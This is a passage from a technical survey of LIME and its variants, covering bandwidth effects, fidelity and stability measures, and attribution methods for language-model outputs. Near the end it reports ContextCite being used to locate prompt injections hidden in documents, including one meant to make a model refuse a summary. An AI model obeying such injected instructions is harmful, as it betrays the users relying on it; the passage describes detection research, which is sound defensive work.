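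For text, Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear models that take TF-IDF values as input. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in other documents, and the values are scaled so that the document's whole list of values has length one. The model's prediction is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a TF-IDF value. One would hope that LIME's weight for a word equals its term. It is in fact about 1.36 times as large:

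*β*ⱼ ≈ 1.36 × (coefficient of word *j*) × (TF-IDF value of word *j*)

The extra 36% comes from the scaling. When LIME deletes words, the remaining words' values increase to keep the vector's length at one, so each remaining word contributes more in the altered texts than in the original. The factor is roughly the same for every word if no single word dominates the document, so the words keep their ranking. But a reader who takes a word's weight as its share of the prediction will overestimate that share by about a third. The derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth, but the formula also matched the software's output at the default bandwidth for a review with 29 distinct words.

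The weights are harder to interpret for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for a linear model, each weight is the model's own coefficient times a constant, so a column that the model ignores gets a weight of zero, as it should. But the constant differs from column to column. For a component such as "age between 20 and 28", it is the difference between the average age inside the range and the average age outside it, with nearby rows counting more in both averages. The size of this difference depends on where the range lies.

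Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a model that takes ten columns, computes 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ and ignores the other eight. The two columns matter equally, in opposite directions, but LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. A user would wrongly conclude that the first column matters almost three times as much as the second. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the weights, and for tables that advice seems hard to dispute.

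### Close relatives among gradient methods

Many complicated models are smooth, meaning that a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Over short distances such a model is nearly linear, so the formula for linear models should apply approximately, with gradients in place of the coefficients. To test this, Garreau and Mardaoui faded each picture towards its replacement colours in 20 steps and averaged the gradient along the way, because the gradient at the original picture alone can be almost zero. Multiplying each pixel's average gradient by its change in colour gives an existing explanation method called integrated gradients. LIME's weight for a patch should then be close to the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels.

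They compared the five highest-ranked patches under the two methods, using 1,000 images for each network and the same overlap measure as in the malaria study. On 32-by-32-pixel pictures, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On ordinary photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.05. A score of 0.35 means that the lists typically share two or three of their five patches, so for a large network the two methods are related but far from interchangeable. Even where the lists agreed, the sizes of the weights differed considerably. For models that aren't smooth, the two methods are no longer related. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and integrated gradients would give every patch a zero.

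*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves an exact equivalence between SmoothGrad, a gradient method, and C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME without masks. C-LIME adds random noise from a bell curve to each numerical feature, counts all the altered inputs equally and fits a linear model to the features themselves. Its weights converge to the original model's average gradient over the noisy inputs, which SmoothGrad computes directly. Each weight is therefore a slope averaged over a neighbourhood whose size depends on the amount of noise.

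This makes LIME similar to the gradient explanations that Baehrens and colleagues proposed in 2009, with averaging added. The result doesn't apply to words or patches, which are either present or absent and so have no slope. It suggests that some of LIME's odd behaviour on tables comes from dividing columns into ranges, since C-LIME skips that step and recovers the gradient of a linear model without distortion.

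### A formula for attention models

The models in these proofs are much simpler than modern language models. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, moved somewhat closer by analysing a small network with attention, the mechanism at the heart of language models. Their network classifies the sentiment of a text. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a positive attention score, uses the scores to average a list of numbers called the token's value vector, and passes the average through a final layer. The network can do this several times in parallel and average the results. For a single pass, LIME's weight for a word that occurs once, at position *t*, settles on approximately

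*β* ≈ 3/2 × *W*(*α*ₜ*v*ₜ − *α*ₕ*v*ₕ)

Here *α*ₜ is the word's attention score, *v*ₜ is its value vector and *W* is the final layer. The terms *α*ₕ and *v*ₕ are the score and vector that the placeholder "UNK" would have in the same position. LIME thus measures what the word contributes to the output compared with what the placeholder would contribute.

People often use attention scores as explanations, but the formula shows two problems with this. The scores are always positive, so they can't indicate whether a word counts for or against the predicted class. They also ignore the final layer, which can cancel out everything a word contributes. Such a word can have a high attention score but no effect on the prediction, and its LIME weight will correctly reflect only the comparison with the placeholder. In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, average attention ranked "popular" as the most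 important word in a text, while LIME and the gradient methods ranked "questionable" first. LIME also marked "questionable" as negative, which most of the gradient methods did not.

On the other hand, a word that the network treats much like the placeholder gets a weight near zero, even if the network gives it a lot of attention. The same happens with a patch of blue sky, because replacing it with its mean colour barely changes the image. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that users should choose the placeholder carefully.

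The network in the proof has only one layer and lacks some standard parts of larger models. The proof also assumes a large bandwidth and long texts without repeated words, although the formula fitted the software's default output well on real reviews with some repetition. In a network with many layers, small approximation errors could build up from one layer to the next, so the formula may not hold.

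### The bandwidth problem

Many of these formulas assume that all masks count equally. With a finite bandwidth, the limits still exist but depend on the bandwidth, sometimes heavily.

In the three-word example, the weights depend on the bandwidth. With equal counting, "food" had a weight of 0.75 and the other two words had 0.25 each. Applying the software's kernel to the same eight masks, with the default bandwidth of 0.25, gives a proximity of 1 to the full text, 0.76 to texts with one word missing, 0.24 to texts with two missing and almost nothing to the empty text. The weight for "food" falls to 0.46 and the others to 0.22, and the intercept rises to 0.26. Reducing the bandwidth further pushes all three weights towards zero, because the model outputs 1 for the full text and for every text with one word missing. Depending on the bandwidth, a correct least-squares fit can make "food" three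 times as important as "about", twice as important or not important at all.

A weight can change sign when the bandwidth changes. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of "came" in one document against the bandwidth and found that it was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A user with the default bandwidth of 0.25 would see "came" as evidence for the prediction, while a user with a bandwidth of about 0.1 would see it as evidence against. The documentation of ELI5, another library with its own version of LIME, contains a similar warning that a different neighbourhood size can lead to opposite explanations.

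In tables, an important column can drop out of the explanation. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 for the model 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, the second column's weight vanished, while the first column's weight stayed clearly non-zero. This happens because the weight depends on the difference between averages inside and outside the range. If the range lies between low and high values, some bandwidth may make the two averages equal, and then the component carries no information about a linear trend. The model still depends on the column as much as before, but the output gives no sign of this, so a user would conclude that the second column didn't matter.

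Garreau and von Luxburg looked in their formulas for a rule for choosing the bandwidth and did not find one. If the bandwidth is too large, the surrogate has to fit the model over a wide range of inputs, which a linear function can't do if the model is complicated. If it is too small, almost all the inputs that count have the same mask as the original, and the surrogate is just a constant. A year later, Mardaoui and Garreau still knew of no principled way to choose, and they called the default unsatisfactory in many respects. It would be sensible for the software to compute the weights at several bandwidths and flag any word whose weight changes sign. This would take little extra computation, because changing the bandwidth only changes how much each mask counts, and the black-box model does not need to run again.

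The theory also gives little help in deciding how many altered inputs to use. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights will be close to their limit if there are enough altered texts, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by more than 500. For images the power is seven. Both bounds also grow very quickly as the bandwidth shrinks. At the default of 0.25, the bandwidth alone contributes a factor of more than 10²⁷ for images and more than 10⁶⁹ for text, so no one could run a model as many times as the bounds require.

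These bounds give a number of altered inputs that is guaranteed to be enough, but far fewer may be enough in practice. In Garreau and Mardaoui's shape-detector test, 1,000 altered images were enough, though the test used handwritten digits, which have only a handful of patches, and photographs have many more. For C-LIME, Agarwal and colleagues proved a much smaller bound that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and in their experiments the method needed even fewer altered inputs than that. For ordinary LIME with words or patches, the number proven to guarantee a stable answer is far larger than the 1,000 or 5,000 altered inputs that the software uses.

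## How closely the surrogate matches the model and whether the result repeats

A LIME explanation can fail in two ways. The surrogate may match the black-box model poorly near the input (low local fidelity), or a second run may highlight different components (low stability). One can occur without the other. In the three-word example, every run that uses all eight masks returns the same weights, yet the surrogate predicts 1.25 where the model outputs 1. Getting the same answer from two runs is therefore evidence of stability, but not of fidelity.

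### Measuring fidelity

The usual measure is the R-squared from the three-word example, with errors on nearby inputs counting more:

*R*² = 1 − Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² / Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *f̄*)²

Here *f̄* is the black-box model's average output over the altered inputs. A score of 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) applies this measure to two neural networks. One detects faults in a power system from six current and voltage readings, and the other predicts a building's energy use. The paper reports that LIME worked well for the fault detector, which is nearly linear over most of its inputs, and less well for the energy model, where the type of building has a very non-linear effect.

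LIME computes R-squared on the same altered inputs that it used to fit the surrogate, which can make the fit look better than it is. Without a penalty, a linear surrogate with 100 weights can usually fit 100 altered pictures exactly, whatever the network outputs for them. Testing the surrogate on new inputs is safer. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) drew 50,000 new inputs and computed the root mean squared error, a kind of average error in the units of the model's output. For a classifier, an error of 0.1 means that the surrogate typically misses the probability by about ten percentage points. However, this error can be small just because the model's output hardly varies in a small neighbourhood. R-squared accounts for this by dividing the squared error by the variation in the output.

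### Models whose important words are known

A more direct test uses a model whose important features the researchers already know. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited them to using at most ten words per prediction. LIME then listed ten words for each test review. On average, these lists contained over 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

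The gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues recovered far fewer of the words the model relied on than LIME did. A greedy procedure similar to that of Martens and Provost, which removes one word at a time, did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect a word that matters only when others are missing. The result for decision trees is therefore evidence in LIME's favour.

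But the test suited LIME in several respects. The classifiers took words as input, so the components were the same features that the models used. The list had room for ten words, and the correct answer never had more than ten. Logistic regression adds up a contribution from each word and then converts the total to a probability, which a linear surrogate can imitate closely. LIME also used 15,000 altered texts per explanation, three times the software's default. The test checked only whether the list contained the right words, so a list with the right words but the wrong weights would have received a perfect score.

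A deep image network works with pixels, and almost any patch may shift its output a little, in which case there is no correct list of ten patches to recover. The effect of one patch can also depend heavily on the others. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) explain a prediction by the Inception network, which labelled a photograph of a husky "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided the picture into 11 patches, and the two most important had weights of about 0.41 and 0.33. With only the first of these visible, the probability was 77%. The surrogate predicted that adding the second would raise it by 33 percentage points, but it rose by only four, to 81%. The weight of 0.33 may be correct as an average, but it is a poor guide to the second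 patch's effect when the first is already visible.

Planting a feature makes it possible to run a version of the known-features test on deep networks. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used two traffic-sign networks that had learned to misclassify any sign with a certain small pattern on it. When such a network misreads a marked sign, the pattern is the reason, so a good explanation should highlight it. LIME could highlight as many pixels as the pattern covered. The average overlap, measured with the same coefficient as in the malaria study, was 0.385 for one network and 0.599 for the other, which means LIME found a little over half of the pattern in the first case and about three quarters in the second. These results are respectable but well below 90%, even though a planted pattern that determines the output by itself should be easier to find than the mixture of evidence behind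 an ordinary prediction.

### How much the answer varies

To measure stability, researchers explain the same prediction many times and compare the results. The Jaccard coefficient works for lists as well as areas: it is the number of components in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of five that share three components score 3/7, or about 0.43. Kendall's W compares whole rankings and runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Nanduri and colleagues instead repeat LIME ten times and measure how far the weights lie from their average. They describe the results as very consistent for the fault detector and more variable for the energy model. (The near-perfect stability scores in their comparison table are for SHAP, and measure something else: how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.)

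Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 20 times on each of three predictions. One came from a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. The other two came from a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from 600 components (25 measurements at each of 24 points in time). The table shows the average Jaccard coefficient between runs for lists of one to five components, both for LIME and for their own method, S-LIME.

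| Components in the list | Tumour: LIME | Tumour: S-LIME | Patient 1: LIME | Patient 1: S-LIME | Patient 2: LIME | Patient 2: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

For the tumour, LIME always found the same top three measurements but often swapped the first two. For the first patient, two runs agreed on the most important component only 37% of the time, and their lists of five typically had two components in common, so a doctor who ran LIME again would probably get a different explanation. LIME used 1,000 altered inputs in this experiment, a fifth of the software's default for tables, so the default would probably have given somewhat more consistent results.

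Photographs give similar results. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained a network's predictions for 100 photographs with ten random seeds and compared the top 20 patches. With a bandwidth of 0.25 and more than 2,000 altered images per explanation, the average Jaccard coefficient was about 0.4, which means two runs typically shared 11 or 12 of their top 20 patches.

### Where the variation comes from

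The main source of variation between runs is the random choice of masks. With few altered inputs, a patch can look important because it happened to be present in pictures that the network recognised for other reasons. Drawing more masks reduces this noise but takes longer. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user who wanted an answer within 20 seconds could use only about 100 altered pictures of a Bernese mountain dog, and three runs highlighted noticeably different patches. The variation increases if LIME uses the Lasso to shorten the list of components, because the Lasso tends to select irrelevant ones early on.

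As the previous section described, changing the bandwidth can change the weights and even reverse a sign. The bandwidth also affects how much the weights vary between runs at the same setting, because when it is small, only a few altered inputs have much influence on the fit. A larger bandwidth makes the weights steadier but usually reduces fidelity somewhat.

The explanation may also change when the input changes slightly, which Knab and colleagues count as another form of instability. In a table, if a passenger's age moves from just below 28 to just above it, another component replaces "age between 20 and 28". In a photograph, a slight change in colour can move the boundaries between patches. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a faithful explanation has to differ when the model processes the two inputs very differently. A method that always gave similar inputs similar explanations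 would therefore sometimes be wrong.

Users can remove the variation between runs by fixing the random seed, so that LIME draws the same masks every time. Sokol and Flach call this "an illusion of stability". The explanation still depends on an arbitrary choice of masks, and the user doesn't see what other masks would have produced.

### Adding inputs until the ranking settles

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, keeps adding altered inputs until a repeat would probably give the same ranking. It chooses components one at a time. At each step, it looks for the component most strongly correlated with the part of the model's output that the components chosen so far have not explained. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the estimated correlations of the two best candidates. S-LIME accepts the first candidate only if

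*c*₁ − *c*₂ > *Z*√(2*s*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of altered inputs, *s*² measures how much the difference varies from one altered input to another, and *Z* is set by the level of confidence (about 1.64 for 95%). The factor of 2 is there because a repeat would bring sampling noise of its own. If the gap is too small, S-LIME works out how many inputs it would need and starts again with that many. For example, if the gap is half the required size, it uses four times as many.

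The table shows how well this works, but LIME had only 1,000 altered inputs, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the random forest and 100,000 for the sepsis network. S-LIME needs a limit because two components may matter equally, and then no number of inputs will separate them. The remaining disagreement about the tumour arose in this way, because two measurements had nearly the same effect and either could rank fifth.

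S-LIME finds the explanation that LIME would reach with enough inputs, but it does not improve fidelity, so that explanation may still come from a surrogate that fits the model badly. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that a linear model with a few features might not suit a recurrent network. Their sepsis explanations are highly repeatable, but this is not evidence that five components describe the network's behaviour.

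### Drawing different altered inputs

Tan and colleagues argue that LIME makes little use of most of its altered images. For a photograph with 20 patches and a bandwidth of 0.25, they calculate a proximity of about 10⁻⁷ for a picture with one patch missing and 10⁻⁷⁰ for one with half its patches missing. Nearly all of LIME's random pictures have about half their patches missing, so they have almost no effect on the fit. The ridge penalty then dominates and pushes all the surrogate's weights towards zero, leaving their ranking to be determined by noise. In the experiments, R-squared was also close to zero at this bandwidth. The ranking became more stable when the researchers counted all pictures equally, which supports their explanation.

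However, these figures are for the Euclidean distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for images. With the software's default cosine distance, a picture with half its patches missing still has a proximity of 0.50, so the penalty should matter much less. The near-zero R-squared therefore probably comes from combining a Euclidean distance with a bandwidth of 0.25, and people who use the default settings may not see a value that low.

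Tan and colleagues propose a framework called GLIME that changes how the method draws the altered inputs. One version, GLIME-Binomial, accounts for proximity in the sampling itself. It keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/*σ*²)), where *σ* is the bandwidth, and then counts all the pictures equally. With enough pictures, it gives the same weights as LIME with the Euclidean distance, but its rankings were stable with 200 to 400 pictures, while LIME's were still unstable after 2,000.

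At a bandwidth of 0.25, though, this result is less impressive, because the formula removes any given patch only about once in nine million draws. A run with 400 pictures of 100 patches each would almost certainly consist of 400 copies of the original photograph. Such a run can't distinguish between patches, and it would give the same useless answer every time. At a bandwidth of 1, the formula removes about a quarter of the patches, so a stable ranking means more. GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer pictures than LIME at that bandwidth, although LIME also improved as the bandwidth grew.

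The theoretical advantage is also uncertain. Tan and colleagues prove that GLIME-Binomial is stable with a number of pictures that grows with the fifth power of the number of patches, while their bound for LIME grows exponentially. But Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for LIME, which leaves out the penalty, does not grow exponentially.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds slight random noise to the picture instead of removing patches. It needs no replacement value, so the explanation can't depend on one. Its R-squared was higher than LIME's, partly because a network's response to slight noise is usually closer to linear than its response to missing patches. But like C-LIME, it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, so it doesn't show what the network would do without the dog.

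### Bringing in prior knowledge

BayLIME, from Zhao and colleagues, combines the new altered inputs with an earlier estimate of the weights. In the simplest case, with one component, the result is

weight = *λ*/(*λ* + *k*) × (prior estimate) + *k*/(*λ* + *k*) × (new estimate)

Here *λ* is the number of data points the prior estimate counts as, and *k* is the effective number of new data points, adjusted for their proximity and noise. If both are 200, the resulting weight is halfway between the two estimates. The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs, another explanation method, or a tool that searches a network for planted patterns.

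The prior stays the same from run to run, so it reduces variation in the new estimate. Zhao and colleagues repeated explanations of house-price predictions 200 times. With fewer than about 200 altered inputs, Kendall's W was very low for LIME and higher for BayLIME with an informative prior. BayLIME's weights also changed less than LIME's when the bandwidth changed. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME, so the gain came from the added information rather than the Bayesian formula.

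The prior improved fidelity a little. In the test with planted patterns, the overlap rose from 0.385 to 0.406 for one network and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other. For the first network, the tool that supplied the prior had marked an area close to the pattern but with zero overlap. For ordinary photographs, Zhao and colleagues took the prior from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients from inside the network. They removed patches in order of importance and recorded how fast the probability fell. BayLIME did better than LIME with 100 to 400 altered images, but the difference shrank as the number grew.

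BayLIME also shows how an explanation can be perfectly repeatable and wrong. If there are hardly any new inputs, the formula returns the prior, which is identical in every run. Adding some inputs can at first lower the agreement between runs, because the explanation begins to depend on noisy evidence about the model. A user who judged only by stability would prefer the explanation that contained no such evidence. Zhao and colleagues accept that with a bad prior the result may be "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that any Bayesian method depends on trustworthy evidence, which is true, but a user who already had trustworthy knowledge of the weights would need LIME less. People can also deliberately build a model so that explanations of this kind mislead, and a repeatable explanation of such a model may be just as misleading as an unstable one.

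### Surrogates that are not linear

Using more inputs, better sampling or prior knowledge still leaves the surrogate linear. If the model's behaviour near the input isn't additive, matching it requires a different kind of surrogate.

LIMEtree, from Sokol and Flach, uses a regression tree. The tree checks whether a certain patch is present, then checks another patch that depends on the result, and ends in a leaf with predicted probabilities for several classes. After fitting the tree, LIMEtree takes the picture with the fewest missing patches that leads to each leaf, runs the black-box model on it, and replaces the leaf's probabilities with the model's output. The tree then matches the model's output exactly for those pictures, provided that a given mask always produces the same picture.

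In one example, a network classified a photograph of a dog with a ball as "tennis ball" with a probability of over 99%. It still predicted "tennis ball" when only the ball patch and either one of two neighbouring patches were left. When both neighbours were removed but the ball was left visible, it predicted "golden retriever" with a probability of 91%. A linear surrogate can give all three patches positive weights, but it can't represent the rule that the ball patch must appear with at least one of the two neighbours.

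The guarantee covers only one of the pictures that lead to each leaf. To be exact for every mask, the tree needs a leaf for each one, which means 2^*d* leaves for *d* patches. The example had eight patches, after the researchers had merged some by hand, so 256 leaves were enough. A photograph with 100 patches would need about 10³⁰. A complete tree is in effect a table of the model's outputs, in which readers can look up particular combinations, but nobody could read it as a whole. Even then, the match is exact only for pictures made with the chosen patches and replacement colour. When Sokol and Flach showed only the most important patch of the husky and filled the rest with black instead of mean colours, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 9% instead of 77%.

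In December 2025, Shrestha and colleagues proposed HF-LIME for tabular data. Its surrogate consists of connected straight segments, so the effect of a feature can be steep in one range and flat in another. HF-LIME also samples inputs directly from a ball around the original input, a technique from the earlier method LEMON, which uses a linear surrogate. The table shows the errors for a neural network on five datasets at LIME's default bandwidth.

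| Dataset | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver disease | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

On the breast cancer and credit data, LIME did worse than a surrogate that always returned 0.5, whose error on a probability can never exceed 0.5. Averaged across all the models and bandwidths tested, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the sampling and a smaller part from the bends. On the breast cancer data in the table, the linear surrogate did better.

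The test probably favours the two newer methods, because Shrestha and colleagues drew the test inputs the same way these methods draw their training inputs. They also describe HF-LIME as more stable, but they measured how much the error varied across explained inputs, not whether a second run would give the same explanation. They have not yet extended HF-LIME to images.

### Choosing between the variants

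Few studies compare these repairs with one another, so it is hard to say which is best. Knab and colleagues found that many papers on LIME variants compare the new method only with the original LIME. About half of the variants have no public code, which makes wider comparisons harder and keeps other researchers from checking the published results. When researchers do compare with another variant, they often use S-LIME or BayLIME, because both have public code.

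Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME only with LIME and LEMON. They mention BMB-LIME, a 2024 method that had already used the same kind of bent surrogate, but did not include it in the comparison, so their results leave open whether HF-LIME improves on its closest predecessor.

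## Explaining text that a language model generates

The methods described so far explain a single number, such as the probability of "Eskimo dog". A language model that answers a question from a long report produces a passage of text instead, and the user may want to know which sentences of the report the answer came from. Removing a sentence and running the model again produces another passage, so someone must decide how to express the difference between the two passages as a number before a regression can use it. The inputs are also much longer than a film review and each run of a large model costs money, so a method that needs 5,000 altered inputs may be too expensive.

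### Turning a passage into a number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare several ways to do this. If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the program can use the log-probability of the original answer. It alters the prompt but does not let the model write a new answer. Instead, it feeds the original answer to the model one token at a time and averages the log-probabilities:

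*S*(*x*) = (1/*ℓ*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the altered prompt, *y*ₜ is token *t* of the original answer, and *ℓ* is the number of tokens in that answer. For a one-token answer, this is the log-probability of a class, as in ordinary classification.

Many commercial models return only text, so the model has to write a new answer to each altered prompt. A second program then compares each new answer with the original, which might be "The meeting is on Tuesday".

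| Number | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original answer | How likely the model still is to write exactly these words | That the model would now say the same thing differently ("It takes place on Tuesday") |
| Embedding similarity | How close the two answers are in overall meaning | A small change that matters ("Thursday" for "Tuesday") |
| BERTScore | How well the individual words of the two answers match in context | The same kind of small change |
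| BARTScore | How probable the original answer is, according to a second language model that has read the new one | Anything the second model misjudges |
| Entailment | Whether the new answer follows from the original, according to a model trained to judge this | Lost detail ("The meeting is on a weekday") |

The choice of score affects which parts of the input rank highest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between explanations based on BERTScore and those based on a variant of BARTScore for a news summariser, and 0.83 for a question-answering model. Explanations based on log-probability differed more from the rest. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked text and measured the change in three ways, the log-probability explanations did well on all three. The researchers therefore recommend log-probability where it is available and BERTScore as the closest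 substitute.

The 88 machine-learning practitioners in their user study disagreed and rated the BERTScore explanations as more faithful. But they could judge only whether a highlight looked right, like the participants who rated image patches for Knab and colleagues. The removal test is therefore better evidence of faithfulness.

Another weakness of log-probability is that it scores each token given the original tokens before it. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so the second stays probable even when the program deletes the birth date from the source document. An explanation of the second sentence alone may therefore highlight nothing in the document.

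### ContextCite, step by step

That example comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, who adapted LIME to the documents that a model receives along with a question. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Draw random masks that keep each sentence with a probability of one half. In most cases 32 masks are enough.
3. For each mask, delete the missing sentences and compute the probability *p* of the original answer, or of one statement in it.
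4. Convert each probability to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, whereas a sum of weights could easily leave the range from 0 to 1.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso and use its coefficients as the sentences' weights.

ContextCite has no proximity kernel, so all masks count equally. Like LIME for photographs, it describes how the model responds when about half of the components are missing. Unlike K-Lasso, it keeps the weights that the Lasso fits.

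In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 altered texts to determine 98 weights and an intercept, but ContextCite used 32. This works if most weights are zero, because the number of altered texts the Lasso needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter and only with the logarithm of the total. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the assumption by deleting one sentence at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages. Usually only a few deletions changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each.

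The ContextCite paper tested its method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. One test removed the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. The other applied new random masks, added up the weights of the sentences that remained under each mask, and checked whether these sums ranked the masks in the same order as the answer's actual probabilities did. With 32 calls to the model, ContextCite matched or beat attention scores, gradients, similarity in meaning and the removal of one sentence at a time. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, another small model. The sentences ContextCite found were also more influential than those found by the same regression with SHAP's mask weighting, especially when there were few calls.

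Both tests delete sentences in the same way as the method itself, so they can't reveal problems with deletion. For example, deleting the middle sentence of "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. The method may then credit the middle sentence for an answer about San Francisco because deleting it changed the meaning of the last sentence.

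ContextCite looks for text that affected the model's output, including text the model misread, whereas a citation written by a chatbot is meant to point to text that supports a statement, whether or not the model used it. If the model learned a fact in training, a sentence stating that fact can get a weight near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this difference between influence and support to check answers. They gave Llama-3-8B only the top-ranked sentences and asked it whether these supported its answer. This separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones better than giving it the whole text again.

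They also used ContextCite to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. They state that the injected text ranked first more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results range from 85% to 99%. The 85% and 90% figures come from sets of only about 20 attacks each, and the 99% from 91 attacks. At least one of the misses was probably not a mistake. The attack was supposed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about a town, but the model refused even without the injected text. ContextCite ranked first a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire.

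### Narrowing down a long document

Sentences are convenient components, but a lawyer may want to know which words in a clause mattered. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as components, the weights predicted the effects of removing them less accurately than when they used sentences. An answer may depend on many words at once, and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with sentences and then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. One version fits a linear surrogate and is called C-LIME, but it is unrelated to the noise-based C-LIME of Agarwal and colleagues. MExGen's C-LIME uses a fixed number of altered inputs per component, for example ten, and never removes more than a few components at once. Its surrogate therefore approximates the model's behavior on inputs close to the original,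 while ContextCite's does so on inputs with half the text removed.

The researchers compared MExGen with a version of SHAP for long texts on five combinations of model and dataset. They removed up to 20% of the tokens, highest-ranked first, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen's C-LIME scored higher every time. The largest gap was 14.7 against 10.7, for a small summariser, and the smallest was 31.7 against 30.7, for a larger one. Removing one component at a time scored almost as high as C-LIME for the small summariser (14.1 against 14.7) and for question answering (59.9 against 61.2), so C-LIME's regression added little there. It added more for the larger summariser, where C-LIME scored 21.3 against 18.4 on one dataset and 31.7 against 28.3 on the other.

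*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) applied this approach to contracts of around 6,000 words. With a thousand altered inputs and thousands of words, LIME has too few data points to separate the words' effects, and the weights are mostly noise. Focus-LIME therefore starts the search on a cheaper proxy model. It runs LIME on the proxy with paragraphs as components, keeps the top-ranked paragraphs, splits them into sentences and repeats the process until little text is left. It then queries the expensive model, removing words from the remaining text and leaving the rest of the contract in place. For a question about which state's law governed a contract, it highlighted "Governing", "Law" and "Illinois".

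The table shows how much the expensive model's output changed when the researchers deleted the highest-ranked words. Zero means no change.

| Method | GPT-4o, contracts | DeepSeek V3, contracts | GPT-4o, scientific papers | DeepSeek V3, scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 altered inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME on the proxy only, 10,000 altered inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME, expensive model does both stages | 0.489 | 0.535 | 0.291 | 0.273 |
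| Focus-LIME with the proxy Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.481 | 0.524 | 0.287 | 0.287 |

Using the proxy barely reduces fidelity, and most of the improvement comes from narrowing the text. But LIME on all the words at once is easy to beat. A sentence-level Lasso like ContextCite's would have been a harder test, and Liu and colleagues do not include one as a baseline. They also used only yes/no questions, so the results are little evidence about long written answers. If the proxy misses a clause that the expensive model relies on, the clause stays in every altered input and the user never learns that it mattered.

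### Redundant passages and combinations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information, because the answer changes only if all of them are removed.

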